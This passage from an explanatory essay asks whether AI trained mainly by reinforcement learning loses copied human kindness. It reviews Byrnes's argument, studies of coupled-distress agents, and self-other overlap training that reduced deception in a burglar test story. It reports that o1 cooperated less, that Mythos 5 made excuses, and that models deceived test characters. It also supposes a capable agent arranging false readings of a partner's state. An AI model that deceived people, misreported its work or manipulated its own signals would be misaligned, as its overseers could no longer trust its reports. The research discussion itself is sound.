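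2. Human brains don't work this way. A waiter who expects a customer to shout doesn't start shouting himself. People imitate others when they want to, and the wanting comes from inborn rewards.
3. An AI that learns mainly by reinforcement, trying things and repeating what earns reward, will adopt whatever plans work, whether or not they are kind.

Therefore, as AI gets more of its ability from reinforcement learning, it will keep less of the kindness it copied. Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to be brain-like learners that rely little on imitation, and to be ruthless unless engineers give them something like human social drives. In a later post, he suggested people find such minds hard to imagine because nearly everyone they know has Approval Reward.

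One reader questioned the second step, wondering whether babies might absorb kindness from their culture without any reward, as they seem to learn that hidden objects still exist. Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks behave as if hidden objects still exist, even when they have never met another animal. He added that there is no culture where people are kind because it has never occurred to anyone to be mean, and that people choose to be kind each time based on what they want. The reader accepted that human motives work differently from those of language models, but still thought culture might shape people's social drives.

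Byrnes's reply is convincing about motives. A child can absorb the idea of kindness from the people around her and still decide to take her brother's toy. But Pope thinks brains also learn mostly by prediction, and if he is right, brains and language models differ less than Byrnes believes.

The third step is easier to test, but the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, cooperated far less than GPT-4o, as Byrnes would expect. AISI also suspects that rewards for finished tasks encouraged Mythos 5's excuses, which fits his view. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed cooperative when it reasoned at length, and Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has decreased across its released models over time. All of these systems started with human text, so they can't show what a powerful AI trained by reinforcement learning alone would be like.

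### Building the mechanism in

If Byrnes is right, engineers will need to build in something that makes an AI care. In 2025 Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man reported that simulated agents helped one another when another's distress affected their own internal state, but not when they could merely observe it. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced this distinction in an agent simple enough to inspect completely. The agent tries to keep its energy near a target, and its distress is:

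distress = own shortfall + λ × partner's shortfall

Here λ sets how much the partner's shortfall counts toward the agent's distress. Suppose the target energy level is 0.7, the agent is at 0.55 and its partner is at 0.20, so their shortfalls are 0.15 and 0.50. If λ is zero, the agent's distress is 0.15 however hungry the partner gets. If λ is 0.95, the agent's distress is 0.625, most of it from the partner's shortfall. With these energy levels in Sanyal's simulation, an agent with one piece of food ate it when λ was below about 0.91 and passed it to its partner when λ was higher.

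In a second task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner at the other. It did so when λ was at least 0.25, unless moving and staying alive used too much energy, in which case it never helped. An agent that could observe its partner's energy but had λ set to zero never helped either. As Sanyal acknowledges, that result was certain in advance because λ was the only way the partner's state could affect the agent's choices.

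The agent also stopped helping when Sanyal fed it false readings of the partner's energy. This toy agent had no way to avoid the readings it was given, but a more capable one might arrange false readings for itself, much as people in Byrnes's account avoid thinking about a friend's pain.

People who have given a kidney to a stranger respond more similarly to a stranger's pain and their own than other people do. AE Studio, the consultancy that wants to reverse-engineer human prosociality, has tried to produce a similar overlap between self and other in language models. In 2024 Marc Carauleanu, Berg and colleagues gave a model pairs of nearly identical sentences, one about itself and one about someone else, and trained it to make its internal activity more alike for the two.

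The researchers tested the training with a story about a burglar named Bob. One room holds a valuable object and another a cheap one, and the model has to tell Bob which room to go to. Before the training, Mistral 7B, a small model, sent him to the room with the cheap object in 73.6 percent of cases, and afterwards in 17.2 percent. For two larger models the rate fell from 100 percent to 9.3 and 2.7 percent, with little effect on their other abilities. The method needs no list of lies to avoid, which is an advantage if designers can't anticipate every lie. But Mistral still usually deceived the other character when the researchers changed the story to a treasure hunt.

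These were short tests with one question each, so they can't show whether the training would have restrained a model in the middle of a task like Mythos 5's. They also measured honesty, which is only part of caring about people and can conflict with the rest, since someone who cared about the owner of the house would have lied to Bob.
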